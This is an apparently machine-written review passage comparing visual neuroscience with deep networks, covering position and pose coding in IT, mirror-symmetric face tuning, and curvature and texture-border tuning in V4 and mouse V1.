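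Results from a second set of images fit this explanation. When Hong and colleagues decoded the position and orientation of simple striped patches on a plain grey background, IT lost its advantage. These images had no clutter to interfere with decoding from the early areas.

### Why wide receptive fields need not lose position

A population of neurons with wide receptive fields can encode an object's position as precisely as one with narrow fields, even though each neuron is less precise. If every field doubles in width, each neuron's response changes half as steeply as the object moves. Information about position depends on the square of this slope, so each neuron contributes a quarter as much. But each field also covers four times the area, so four times as many neurons respond to the object, and the two effects cancel. This assumes that the receptive fields cover the visual field evenly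 and that the neurons' noise is independent.

Majima, Sukhanov and colleagues (2017), in *Position Information Encoded by Population Activity in Hierarchical Visual Areas*, looked for position information in human fMRI data. Five people fixed their eyes on a point while a small checkered ball wandered around it. The table gives the correlation between the ball's true position and the position decoded from each area. The last two areas are late in the visual hierarchy and respond to objects and to faces.

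| Area | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| V4 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Lateral occipital complex | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Fusiform face area | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Decoding accuracy for horizontal position did not differ significantly between areas, although receptive fields were larger in the later ones. Vertical position was harder to decode from the later areas. Majima and colleagues attribute this to the receptive fields' centres, which covered a narrower range there, so the assumption of even coverage failed. Participants also had to track the ball mentally, and attention to its position may have made it easier to decode.

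The late areas were no better than V1 in this experiment, whereas IT was clearly better than V4 in Hong and colleagues' main experiment. This difference would be expected if the late areas do better by separating an object from its surroundings, because the ball had none.

### A network trained only on categories

Hong and colleagues then asked whether a network would show the same pattern. They trained a convolutional network to sort photographs into categories, with no labels for position, size or pose. At intervals during training they fitted linear decoders to its last hidden layer, using the images the monkeys had seen.

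As the network got better at naming categories, the other properties also became easier to decode. The architecture stayed the same, so it can't explain this improvement. Every property was easiest to decode from the last hidden layer, much as IT was the best brain area for decoding them.

This differs from some of the earlier results on networks. Bakry and colleagues found that pose was easiest to predict from a middle layer of AlexNet, and Dhar and colleagues found that information about yaw declined as their face network trained. The images may account for part of the difference, since an object on a turntable is easier to pick out than one pasted onto a random photograph. The task also matters, because discarding head angle helps more with identifying people than with telling a face from a boat.

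### How the brain keeps the variables apart

IT's codes for identity and pose share many sites, and Lindsey and Issa's factorization measure shows how far the two interfere. As a formula, the score for a property *p*, such as pose, is

factorization(*p*) = 1 − V(*p*, S) / V(*p*)

V(*p*) is the variance in a population's activity when only *p* changes. S is the subspace in which the other properties drive the activity, and V(*p*, S) is the part of V(*p*) that lies in S. If turning objects causes a variance of 10, of which 2 lies in S, the score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

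The method for finding S in a network starts with 100 scenes, each in ten versions that differ only in *p*. Averaging the network's activity over the ten versions removes most of the effect of *p*, so the remaining differences between scenes come from the other properties. S consists of the main directions of these differences that together cover 90% of the variance.

Lindsey and Issa applied the measure to earlier recordings by Majaj, Hong and colleagues from 128 sites in V4 and 128 in IT. Both invariance and the factorization of identity from the other properties increased from V4 to IT. Position and pose therefore affect responses somewhat less in IT, and much of the variation they still cause lies along different directions of population activity from those that encode identity.

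They tested how much the second change matters by undoing it on a computer. They rotated the set of average responses to each object so that objects differed along the same directions in which responses to a single object varied. In the mug and teapot example, this would tilt the identity axis into the plane in which turning an object moves the activity. The rotation left invariance and the spread of responses to each object unchanged, but a linear decoder became much less accurate at identifying which of 64 objects the monkey had seen, so invariance alone can't explain how well such a decoder reads identity from IT.

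Lindsey and Issa could not vary lighting, background and pose one at a time in the neural data, so they used networks instead. Every property they tested was more factorized in trained networks than in an untrained one. Training made the networks more invariant to background and lighting, but less invariant to pose and camera viewpoint.

They also checked how well each network predicted responses and behaviour in twelve datasets from monkeys and humans. More factorized networks tended to predict them better. Invariance to background and lighting also correlated with better predictions, but invariance to pose and viewpoint did not. A network's factorization and classification accuracy together predicted its match to the brain better than accuracy alone.

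This evidence about the brain is indirect because it rests on a correlation across networks that differ in many ways, although the correlation did hold among networks that all had the ResNet-50 architecture. In the rendered scenes, "camera viewpoint" meant cropping the picture, which moves and enlarges the object without showing another side of it, and "pose" included changes in position and size. The result was similar when Lindsey and Issa used films in which a real camera or real objects moved.

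### Why separate directions could be useful

A brain that only had to name things would gain little from encoding their position in an orderly way. In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) consider an animal that has to learn many tasks that depend on the same latent variables. Each task divides the possible values of these variables into two groups, and the animal learns the division from examples by adjusting the weights in a weighted sum of neural responses.

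They derive a formula for the average error on new examples. The error falls when the responses follow the latent variables more closely and when the activity spreads over more dimensions, but both effects matter less as the number of examples grows. Overlap between the directions for different variables, or between those directions and the noise, causes errors that more examples do not remove. The best code therefore represents independent variables along perpendicular directions. It should shrink the less informative variables when there are few examples and expand them when there are many.

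The formula accurately predicted the errors of decoders fitted to recordings from V4 and IT. This supports the formula, but it doesn't show that evolution or learning shaped IT for many tasks. Lindsey and Issa's networks also became more factorized, even though many of them had learned only to name objects.

### Where human cortex and networks part

Comparisons using human fMRI are less favorable to the networks. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks*, discuss two of their studies that compared people with 14 convolutional networks. In the human brain, object representations in higher areas were more tolerant of changes such as a new position or size than those in lower areas, whereas in the networks this tolerance decreased from lower to higher layers. The brain and the networks also differed in how strongly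 they coded identity relative to other features.

Networks become less tolerant even though their final layers are good at naming objects. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam suggest that the networks group all the views of an object under one label without preserving the relations among objects. Suppose that, at one size, the response to a mug is closer to the response to a bowl than to the response to a chair. A tolerant code keeps these relations when all three objects shrink, but a network can name mugs of both sizes correctly even if the relations change.

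This is compatible with Aubry and Russell's finding that viewpoint accounted for a smaller share of AlexNet's activity towards the output, because a small change in activity can still alter the relations among objects with similar activity patterns. Both results are also compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, because a decoder may find position in a layer whether or not the relations among objects stay the same when position changes.

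### Monkeys that learned to tell objects apart

If learning to name objects makes position easier to read in networks, it might do the same in an animal. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) compared three monkeys trained to tell eight objects apart and three that had no such training. In each training trial, a monkey saw an object for a tenth of a second, on a random background and at a random position, size and rotation, and then chose the matching object from two pictures. The reward depended only on matching the object's identity.

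Afterwards, all six monkeys passively viewed new images of the same objects while the researchers recorded from IT. The researchers matched the two groups for the number and reliability of recording sites, and fitted linear decoders to each group's recordings.

| Property | Gain in decoding accuracy, trained over untrained | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0.120 | 21.3% |
| Vertical position | 0.100 | 20.5% |
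| Distance from the centre | 0.155 | 34.1% |
| Size | 0.133 | 49.8% |
| Rotation, three axes | 0.03 to 0.06 | not significant |

Object identity also became easier to decode, by 22.8%. So training on identity improved the code for position and size by about as much or more, even though they were irrelevant to the task.

The result for rotation is harder to interpret. Judging from the figures, decoding accuracy in the untrained monkeys was about 0.5 for position but only about 0.1 or less for rotation, so there was little decodable rotation information to improve. The decoder also had to work across eight objects, and zero rotation was defined separately for each as its upright, forward-facing view. If IT codes rotation differently for a car than for an apple, such a decoder would miss much of that information.

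Sörensen and colleagues then trained networks on the monkeys' images, using only object labels. They started from 11 networks already trained on large collections of photographs and produced 660 trained versions, of which 208 matched the monkeys' accuracy. In 59 of these, the layer corresponding to IT had changed as much as IT itself on three measures of object coding. The researchers picked these 59 without using position or size, yet the 59 also came closest to the monkeys' gains in position and size. Like the monkeys, they showed little change for rotation.

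Training adjusted all the networks' layers to improve naming, and as a side effect the networks also encoded position and size better. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' experiments, in which training on one variable often made others easier to decode. A similar side effect could explain the monkeys' results even if position was not useful to them.

The study's weak point is that it compared different animals, three in each group, which may have differed before training. For object coding, though, the difference between groups was larger than expected from individual variation. In a control with ten objects that no monkey had trained on, the trained monkey showed no significant advantage. This suggests that its IT was not simply better overall, but the control used only one monkey from each group.

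### Orientation at every stage

Line orientation is the classic example of an early visual feature. Efficient coding theories suggest that later areas should drop it, since V1 already represents it precisely. In *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026) showed two macaques full-screen stripes that leaned left or right, and tried to decode the direction from fMRI.

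Accuracy was about 66% in V1 of both animals, compared with 50% for guessing, and about 60% in TE, the front part of IT. It was above chance at every stage between V1 and TE, except in V3 of one animal, where the result narrowly missed significance. Results in three areas outside the ventral stream were not significant.

The parts of IT that responded to faces, bodies and objects alike carried more information about orientation than those that preferred a single category. Their activity was also more strongly correlated with that of earlier areas while the screen was blank. Karami and colleagues propose that these parts are hubs that receive information from early areas and pass it on to more specialised parts of IT. This remains a hypothesis, because correlated activity can't establish which way information travels.

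They found a similar result in networks trained to name photographs. In the layer before the output, units that responded to all three categories had a larger average difference between their responses to the two patterns (0.18) than units that responded to only one category (0.14). The difference between the groups is small, and a unit that responds strongly to everything can show a larger gap between two patterns without being more selective for orientation. Two orientations are also too few to show whether IT or the networks encode angle continuously, as the curve units in InceptionV1 do. The experiment does show that some orientation information reaches the end of the ventral stream even when the picture contains no object.

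### Does the animal use them?

A decoder fitted to neurons, like a probe fitted to a network, shows only that a variable can be read out. Sörensen and colleagues call such analyses "only a proof-of-principle" and point out that downstream areas probably have access to only some of IT's neurons.

Hong and colleagues also compared IT decoders with people. If judgements of size or pose depend on IT, those that are hard for an IT decoder should also be hard for people, and the results roughly matched this prediction. But another area with similar strengths and weaknesses would fit the results equally well, and the neurons and the judgements came from different species.

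Experiments that alter the brain provide stronger evidence. Disturbing activity in IT has changed how monkeys categorise objects, so IT does contribute to recognition. There is much less evidence of this kind for the other variables. Karami and colleagues cite studies in which damage to V4 or TE impaired monkeys' ability to tell orientations apart. But such damage removes everything the area does, so the monkeys may have lost something other than the orientation code, such as the ability to remember one pattern while comparing it with the next.

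An experiment closer to the edits inside networks would be to train a monkey to report an object's size, find the pattern of IT activity that varies with size, and stimulate IT to shift that pattern. If the monkey uses this pattern to judge size, its reports should shift by a predictable amount, and equally strong stimulation of other patterns should not have this effect. Position would be a poor choice because the monkey could get it from the dorsal stream instead.

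## Why do networks and monkey face cells both respond alike to left and right profiles?

Many cells in the monkey face patch AL respond almost equally to left and right profiles and much less to the frontal view between them, even though the two profiles have little in common as images. The nose, eye and hairline are in different places, and a left profile usually looks more like a left half-profile than like a right profile. Convolutional networks show a similar pattern in their later layers. For example, Aubry and Russell found components of AlexNet that are the same for a view and its mirror image.

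### What the face cells do

Freiwald and Tsao's photographs showed heads in eight orientations: left and right full profile, left and right half-profile, frontal, looking up, looking down, and from the back. In the middle patches, ML and MF, cells that preferred profiles responded to only the left or only the right. In AL, 92 of 215 cells responded at least twice as strongly to one of the full profiles as to a frontal face. On average, these cells responded 92% as strongly to the other profile. Frontal faces suppressed a fifth of them. Researchers usually identify face cells by their response to frontal faces, and by that test many of the profile cells did not appear to be face cells.

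Eight views show a cell's tuning only coarsely, so Freiwald and Tsao also tested 57 AL cells with computer-rendered heads that turned left and right, nodded up and down, and tilted sideways in the picture plane. In 43 of the cells, the response peaked at two orientations that were mirror images of each other.

Across whole populations of cells in ML and MF, each head orientation produced its own cluster of activity patterns, with similar orientations close together. In AL, the two full profiles shared a cluster, the two half-profiles shared another, and the frontal, upward and downward views shared a third. None of the views in the third cluster is a mirror image of another, so AL also tolerates some changes of view other than reflection.

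Information about identity increased along the same route. The person's identity affected the responses of 19% of cells in ML and MF, 45% in AL and 73% in AM. In AM, the response pattern for one person in left profile was more like the pattern for the same person looking up than the pattern for someone else in left profile. AM's responses were also faintly mirror-symmetric, as expected if AM receives signals from AL.

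Freiwald and Tsao suggested that each AL cell adds up signals from cells that respond most to either the left or the right profile of the same person, and that each AM cell adds up signals from AL cells for all of that person's views. The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 is arranged similarly. Their proposal doesn't explain how the brain comes to pair a left profile with a right profile when neighbouring views look more alike.

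Describing the face patches as a single route from ML to AL to AM may also be too simple. *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit* concludes that the patches also form parallel pathways. It cites evidence that ML and AL are more sensitive to head orientation, while MF and another patch, AF, are more sensitive to facial expression.

### Hebbian learning from a turning head

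Leibo and colleagues' face-recognition model compares a new face with a small set of familiar people. In an earlier version, each familiar person had a group of units that each stored one view of that person, and an output unit added up the group's responses. When a new face turned, different units in the group responded, but the total stayed roughly the same. Leibo and colleagues thought it implausible that the brain stores views this way, so they replaced the stored views with weights that each unit learns.

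The learning rule is a version of Hebb's idea that a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together. On its own, this would make the weights grow without limit. Oja's rule, named after Erkki Oja, adds a term that restrains them. If x is the image, w the unit's weights and y = w·x its response, each image changes the weights by

Δw = α (y x − y² w)

where α is a small constant. Since y x = (x xᵀ) w, the average of the first term over all the images is C w, where C is the average of x xᵀ. C records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together, and the paper calls it the covariance. Learning settles when the average change is zero, which means

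C w = λ w

where λ is the average of y². The weights are then an eigenvector of C, a pattern that C stretches but does not otherwise change. A single unit learns the eigenvector with the largest λ. If noise or inhibition between neighbouring units keeps them from all learning the same one, they learn several different eigenvectors.

Now suppose the training images show one face turning from left profile to right profile. Let R be the operation that flips an image from left to right. Because a face is nearly symmetrical, flipping the view at 40° to the left gives the view at 40° to the right, which is also in the set. Flipping every image therefore only changes their order, and C stays the same. In symbols,

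R C = C R

It follows that C (R w) = R (C w) = λ (R w), so the flipped weights are an eigenvector with the same λ. Unless two different eigenvectors happen to share the same λ, R w must be either w or −w. The weights are then either even, which means that flipping leaves them unchanged, or odd, which means that flipping reverses their signs. The unit's response to a flipped image is

w·(R x) = (R w)·x = ± w·x

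The responses to a view and its mirror image can differ only in sign, and squaring removes the sign.

A two-pixel face can illustrate this. Its left profile is (3, 1), its frontal view is (2, 2) and its right profile is (1, 3). Summing x xᵀ over the three images gives a matrix with 14 on the diagonal and 10 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, which is even, and (1, −1)/√2, which is odd.

| View | Even unit | Even unit squared | Odd unit | Odd unit squared |
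|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left profile (3, 1) | 2.83 | 8 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Frontal (2, 2) | 2.83 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Right profile (1, 3) | 2.83 | 8 | −1.41 | 2 |

After squaring, the odd unit responds equally to the two profiles and not at all to the frontal view, much like a profile cell in AL. Without squaring, its responses to the left and right profiles would differ. The even unit responds the same at every angle in this tiny example, but with more pixels, even units' responses can also vary with how far the head has turned. The output unit adds the two squares and gets 10 for each profile and 8 for the frontal view, so its response varies proportionally less with the angle than the odd unit's.

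Leibo and colleagues tested the full model on 40 computer-generated heads, rendered every 5° from 95° left to 95° right. Half served as the familiar people, and the model had to judge whether two images from the other half showed the same person. With enough learned eigenvectors for each familiar person, it did as well as the version with stored views.

The designers did, however, specify much of what produces the mirror symmetry. They assumed a gate that lets only face-like images into the system, although according to *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, there is still a central debate over whether the cortex has such specialised machinery for faces. They used a fixed set of edge filters as the first stage and trained each group of units on a single person turning through the whole range of views. They also chose to square the responses and sum them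 for each person.

The learning rule also matters. When Leibo and colleagues replaced the eigenvectors with the results of independent component analysis, which other Hebb-like rules can compute, the units were no longer mirror-symmetric, even though the faces were just as symmetrical. They suggest that AL may therefore learn by something like Oja's rule. But networks trained in the ordinary way to name objects also develop mirror-symmetric tuning, so the tuning is not strong evidence for that rule.

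### Pooling features that flip with the image

Amirhossein Farzmahdi and colleagues offer another explanation in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (2024). In their account, a network that learns to name symmetrical objects develops features that are equivariant to reflection, meaning that flipping the image flips the map of where each feature appears. Later units then add up each map over the whole image, which discards the positions and therefore the difference between left and right profiles.

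Suppose a feature responds to noses seen from the side, whichever way they point, and its map has three positions. A left profile might give (6, 0, 0), a right profile (0, 0, 6) and a frontal face (0, 2, 0). A unit that adds up the three values outputs 6 for both profiles and 2 for the frontal face, so it is mirror-symmetric. If the feature responded only to noses pointing left, the totals for the two profiles would be 6 and 0, so the unit would not be mirror-symmetric.

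In general, let f(x) be the maps for image x and h any operation that ignores position, such as a sum or a maximum. If f is equivariant to the flip R, then

h(f(Rx)) = h(R f(x)) = h(f(x))

Convolution makes features approximately equivariant to shifts but not to reflection, so a network has to acquire reflection equivariance some other way.

To look for mirror symmetry, Farzmahdi and colleagues rendered 25 objects in each of nine categories from nine angles between left and right profile. For each object, they measured the distance between a layer's responses to every pair of views. They then replaced one view in each pair with its mirror image and calculated the correlation between the old and new distances. If a layer responds alike to mirror-image views, a left profile is as far from a right half-profile as from a left half-profile, and the correlation is high. If it responds alike to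 all views, the distances are only noise, and the correlation is near zero.

In AlexNet trained on photographs, this score was below 0.1 for faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals throughout the convolutional layers, then jumped above 0.6 at fc6, the first layer whose units combine information from the whole image. Cars and boats scored high from the first layer, probably because their fronts and backs look alike, so that a side view is nearly symmetrical. Fruits and flowers, which are roughly round and change little when turned, scored low throughout.

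The jump at fc6 did not occur in an untrained AlexNet. It also did not depend on the particular weights fc6 had learned, because replacing fc6 with a plain average over each map gave very similar scores. The score peaked at the fully connected or pooling layers in six other convolutional networks. It showed no such peak in a vision transformer, which has no such pooling stage, so a network can evidently learn to name objects without this tuning.

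Seungdae Baek and colleagues reported in 2021 that single units with mirror-symmetric tuning occur even in untrained networks. Farzmahdi and colleagues confirmed this, but found that many units meeting the 2021 study's criterion had clearly asymmetric tuning. When they applied a stricter criterion, they found that training more than doubled the number of mirror-symmetric units in the first fully connected layer.

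### Labels that treat mirror images alike

To find out what in the training produces the tuning, Farzmahdi and colleagues trained their own networks, all with the same architecture, and tested them on the rendered objects.

| Training images | Are flipped copies added? | Label of a flipped copy | Mirror-symmetric tuning for faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: animals and vehicles | no | – | considerable |
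| SVHN: digits on house numbers | no | – | very low |
| SVHN, half the images flipped | yes | same as the original | considerable |
| SVHN, half the images flipped | yes | a separate category | low |

The network trained on CIFAR-10 responded alike to left and right profiles, even though the dataset has no category for human faces. The symmetry of the animals and vehicles in the dataset was apparently enough to produce this response.

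The two networks trained on flipped digits are the most informative comparison because they saw exactly the same images. The network that had to give a 7 and a mirrored 7 the same name became mirror-symmetric for faces, while the one that had to tell them apart did not. The difference therefore came from the task. Oja's rule uses no labels, so a layer that learned by it would end up the same for both tasks.

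Farzmahdi and colleagues also identified, for each object, the quarter of the pixels that contributed most to the responses of mirror-symmetric units in AlexNet. Showing the network only those pixels largely preserved the units' tuning, even when the researchers cut the pixels into patches and shuffled the patches. The units were therefore responding mostly to local details, such as a wheel or a nose in profile, and hardly at all to their arrangement.

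### Do the network layers match the face patches?

The first version of the paper included only AlexNet and VGG. Reviewers asked for more modern networks and a comparison with brain data, and Farzmahdi and colleagues added both. They used representational similarity analysis to compare each network layer with Freiwald and Tsao's recordings for the five views from left to right profile.

In AlexNet, the last convolutional layers matched ML and MF best, the first fully connected layer matched AL best, and the fully connected layers matched AM best. To test whether mirror symmetry explained these matches, the researchers split each layer's activity into two parts. They added the activations for an image and its flipped copy to get a part that is unchanged by reflection, and subtracted them to get a part that depends on it. The unchanged part accounted for nearly all of the match with AL and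 AM, while the reflection-dependent part contributed more to the match with ML and MF.

In 2020, Rajani Raman and Haruo Hosoya repeated four earlier monkey experiments on a range of convolutional networks, looking for a layer that reproduced several tuning properties of a patch at once. The higher layers did reasonably well for the anterior patches, but no layer matched the middle ones. This is compatible with the more favourable result from Farzmahdi and colleagues. They looked for the layer that best matched the middle patches, ML and MF, on a single measure, and that layer may still lack other properties of the cells there.

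One reviewer also pointed out a mismatch in VGGFace, a network trained to identify people. Its mirror-symmetric tuning was weaker than that of a similar network trained on objects, although one might expect a face network to be the better model of a face patch. In reply, Farzmahdi and colleagues compared the distances in the two networks:

| Average distance between | VGGFace | VGG16, trained on objects |
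|---|---|---|
| two views of the same face | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| two faces seen from the same angle | 0.84 | 0.58 |

VGGFace separates people more than views, and the object network does the reverse. Training on identity may make a network more tolerant of view changes, like AM, and weaken the intermediate pattern found in AL.

The same reviewer asked whether mirror symmetry is a necessary step towards recognising a face from any angle. Farzmahdi and colleagues replied that it is probably not, because earlier models went directly from view-specific to view-tolerant responses.

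### Inverting a face renderer

A graphics program turns a description of a face, its pose and the lighting into a picture. In *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020) propose that the face patches do the opposite and recover the three-dimensional face from the picture. They trained a network to do this in a single forward pass. Its early stages compute a map of the visible surfaces as seen from the camera, and its later stages convert this map into a description of the face's shape and texture. Mirror-symmetric tuning appeared at an intermediate stage of that conversion.

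This account treats the variables in the face patches as parts of a description of the scene, whereas the pooling account treats mirror symmetry as a by-product of learning to name things. Yildirim and colleagues report that their network fits neural and behavioural data better than the leading computer-vision models do. It also reproduces the hollow-face illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like a normal face that bulges outwards.

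Part of that advantage may come from the choice of competitor. Their comparison used VGGFace as the convolutional network, and one reviewer of the later paper put its shortfall at 10 to 20 percentage points. In Farzmahdi and colleagues' own comparison, networks trained to name objects matched the face patches about as well as the inverse-graphics network did. They also note that the inverse-graphics network pools over the whole image just before the stage where mirror symmetry appears. The pooling could therefore produce the symmetry in this network too, whatever the network is computing. This possibility makes mirror symmetry poor evidence for the inverse-graphics account, though the account could still be right.

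### Turning, nodding and tilting

In *View-symmetric representations of faces in human and artificial neural networks*, Zhu, Watson and colleagues (2025) compared how VGGFace responds to three kinds of head rotation. They used photographs of 15 people turning their heads left and right (yaw) and up and down (pitch), and rotated frontal photographs in the picture plane to imitate a sideways tilt (roll).

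For yaw (turning left or right), the convolutional layers were view-specific, while the fully connected layers responded similarly to mirror-image views. The researchers found no such transition for pitch or roll. They conclude that the symmetry emerges when opposite rotations produce mirror images, which is true of yaw but not pitch.

This explains the result for pitch but not for roll. If a symmetrical face seen from the front tilts 45° clockwise, its mirror image is the same face tilted 45° anticlockwise. VGGFace had also learned from flipped copies of its training photographs, which should have encouraged similar responses to the two tilts. Perhaps the features that respond to strongly tilted faces never became equivariant because such faces are rare in photographs. The monkey cells may differ from the network here, because the four example cells that Freiwald and Tsao describe had mirror-symmetric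 tuning in all three directions, including tilt.

Zhu and colleagues then compared the network with people. They asked 69 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces at five yaw angles, and used fMRI data from 25 people who had seen faces at the same angles. The network's fully connected layers correlated with the ratings and with activity in higher visual areas. Andrews, Watson and colleagues (2024), in a conference abstract on the same work, also report that the convolutional layers correlated with activity in early visual areas.

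### Could simpler image properties explain the symmetry?

The human evidence is harder to interpret than the monkey recordings. The review *Representational geometry* reports mirror-symmetric fMRI responses to faces in many higher visual areas, including some not specialised for faces. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* cites a study that found such responses in the fusiform face area but not the occipital face area, and notes that some researchers attribute them to low-level image properties.

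A head in profile may show more dark hair than a head seen from the front, and equally so in both profiles. An fMRI signal that followed only brightness or contrast would therefore be the same for left and right profiles, even if it didn't represent head orientation. Farzmahdi and colleagues equalised brightness and contrast across their images to rule this out. However, *Understanding visual symmetry-related responses in brains and machines* argues that equalising them over the whole image is not enough, because the primate visual system gives extra weight to the centre of gaze, and the features that trained networks rely on also tend to lie near the centre of the picture.

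This objection is weaker against the main results in monkeys and networks. Freiwald and Tsao showed the same photographs to cells in ML and MF, and those cells distinguished the two profiles. A difference in brightness could still affect AL more than ML, but that would need further explanation. The two networks trained on flipped digits also saw identical test images, so the images can't explain why only one network became mirror-symmetric.

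### Experiments that could separate the explanations

All these accounts predict similar responses to left and right profiles, so finding the pattern in another face network does little to decide between them. Their predictions differ for objects other than faces. Farzmahdi and colleagues expect mirror-symmetric cells for symmetrical objects in other parts of IT, at the same stage of processing as AL, even if the animal has never seen the objects. They have published their rendered objects so that others can test this. In Leibo and colleagues' model, the units would first have to learn from seeing similar objects rotate. Earlier recordings from IT showed some tolerance to reflection of simple shapes, which favours a general mechanism, but they don't show whether that tolerance depends on experience with those shapes.

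Another test is whether the symmetry survives when a face appears off to one side. Leibo and colleagues' Hebbian model should lose it, because the model is mirror-symmetric only for reflections about the middle of the image, while networks that pool over the whole image keep it. AL cells tolerate changes in position fairly well, which fits pooling better, although a version of the Hebbian model that also learned from faces in many positions might tolerate them too.

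Showing AL cells faces that have been cut into patches and rearranged could help to distinguish pooling from inverse graphics. If the cells pool local features, many of them should still respond equally to a left profile and its mirror image after both are shuffled, as AlexNet's units did. If AL is a stage in recovering a three-dimensional face, shuffling should disrupt the responses, because the patches no longer form a face.

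The digit experiment also suggests a way to test how mirror-symmetric tuning is learned. One could reward some young monkeys for telling mirror images of objects apart, and others, shown the same images, for treating each mirror pair as the same. If the task shapes the features, mirror-symmetric tuning should be weaker in the first group. If the cells learn by Oja's rule from the images alone, the two groups should not differ.

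## Which other learned variables have counterparts in neurons?

Besides head orientation, researchers have reported similarities between networks and neurons for the curvature of an object's outline, borders between fine and coarse texture, the number of objects in view, and attributes of faces such as age. The evidence varies a lot. To compare curvature, researchers tested the network and the monkeys on the same shapes, but the match for texture borders is based mainly on a similarity between separate descriptions of the network and the neurons.

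### Curved outlines in V4

Many V4 neurons respond to a particular curve at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) looked for this tuning in AlexNet, which had learned to name objects in photographs without being told where their outlines were.

They used 51 simple shapes, white on black, at up to eight rotations each, which gave 362 images. An earlier study had shown the same shapes to monkeys while recording from 109 V4 neurons, and had described the responses with a simple model. If a point on the outline has curvature c and lies at angle a from the shape's centre, it matches a neuron's preference by

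exp(−(a − μₐ)² / 2σₐ²) × exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²)

where μₐ and μ_c are the preferred angle and curvature, and σₐ and σ_c set how quickly the match weakens away from them. Pospisil and colleagues fitted this model to AlexNet's units one at a time and calculated the correlation, r, between its predictions and each unit's responses.

The best units fitted about as well as the best neurons. One unit in the second convolutional layer preferred sharp points at the upper left (r = 0.78), and one V4 neuron preferred sharp points on the left (r = 0.76). The typical unit fitted somewhat better than the typical neuron, but after a correction for noise in the recordings, the typical neuron fitted better than the typical unit in any layer.

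Training made high r values more common. In an untrained copy of AlexNet, only about 14% of units had an r above 0.5, and none reached the highest values found in the trained network or in V4.

V4 neurons also keep their preferences when a shape moves within the receptive field. But when the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the unit that preferred points at the upper left no longer preferred the same shapes, even though its overall response was still 87% of the maximum. Typical units kept their preferences about as well as V4 neurons only from the fifth convolutional layer onwards. Convolution and pooling alone can't produce this tolerance, because units in the last layers of the untrained copy were rarely as tolerant as typical units in the same layers after training.

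A good fit to plain silhouettes doesn't prove that a unit responds to the outlines of objects, so Pospisil and colleagues examined which photographs excited the best-fitting units. In the second layer, lines and textures, such as those of a bedspread, excited units as strongly as object boundaries did. Units in the middle layers responded more specifically to parts of outlines. One preferred the lower edges of light objects, particularly dogs' paws, and another preferred wolves' ears and steeples. In the two fully connected layers before the output, the best photograph excited the units four to five times as strongly as the best silhouette, so curvature was only part of what drove them. V4 neurons that seem tuned to curvature may also respond to textures or colours that the silhouettes lacked.

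The researchers also used single AlexNet units to predict the V4 responses directly. The best unit predicted 53 of the 109 neurons better than the curvature model, and the model did better for the other 56, but the difference was significant for only 21. Such scores are weak evidence about mechanism, because models that work differently can score almost the same. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* (2023) tested two models of V4, one of which has an extra stage that computes whether a curve bends inwards or outwards. Their median correlations with V4 responses to new shapes were 0.60 with the extra stage and 0.57 without it.

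It is also unclear how much this tuning depends on learning to classify objects. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) compared 23 networks trained on different visual tasks and found that those trained to classify predicted V4 neurons best. The paper suggests that V4's sensitivity to shape could result from classifying objects. But Xie and colleagues' networks predicted the ventral stream almost as well when trained only to report an object's distance or position. Curved outlines may help with those tasks too.

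### Fine texture on one side, coarse on the other

Neuroscientists knew about curvature tuning before anyone looked for it in AlexNet. With texture borders, the network finding came first. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, described fifteen units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. (In the title, "frequency" means spatial frequency, which is higher for finer patterns.)

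Each unit responds most strongly when texture changes from fine to coarse in a particular direction, and together the fifteen cover the full circle. Their weights connect them to two groups of units in the previous layer, one that responds to fine texture, largely regardless of its orientation, and one that responds to coarse texture. The fine-texture group excites each detector on one side of its receptive field and inhibits it on the other, while the coarse-texture group does the reverse. Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, always about 30% of the way through the network.

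These units often respond at object boundaries, since photographs tend to show a sharp object against a blurred background. But they also respond to changes in texture where no object ends, such as at the text of a watermark, so they are not boundary detectors. The next layer combines their signals with other clues, such as edges and colour contrast. Eight of the 20 units in that layer with the strongest connections to them help detect boundaries, and these eight often respond the same way whichever side has the finer texture.

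Ding, Tran and colleagues reported similar neurons in mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (*Nature Neuroscience*, February 2026), a separate study from Ding's work on camera direction. They recorded from V1 while mice viewed 5,100 photographs, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used the network to synthesise the image that should excite a given neuron most, and 20 others that were as different from one another as possible while still producing at least 85% of the maximum predicted response. When the mice saw these 20 images, the neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to the single best image.

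The differences among the 20 images showed which changes barely affected each neuron's response. Many receptive fields had two parts. To excite the neuron strongly, one part had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a particular texture. Images with this structure excited the neurons 86% as strongly as the original 20 did, compared with 31% for images that filled the whole receptive field with texture. About 77% of neurons preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part.

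The researchers next filled the objects and backgrounds of photographs with stripes and ran these pictures through the predictive network. Of 1,200 simulated neurons, 99% preferred a picture that contained a boundary. For 39%, the two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in how fine the stripes were. These percentages are predictions, because the mice did not see the pictures.

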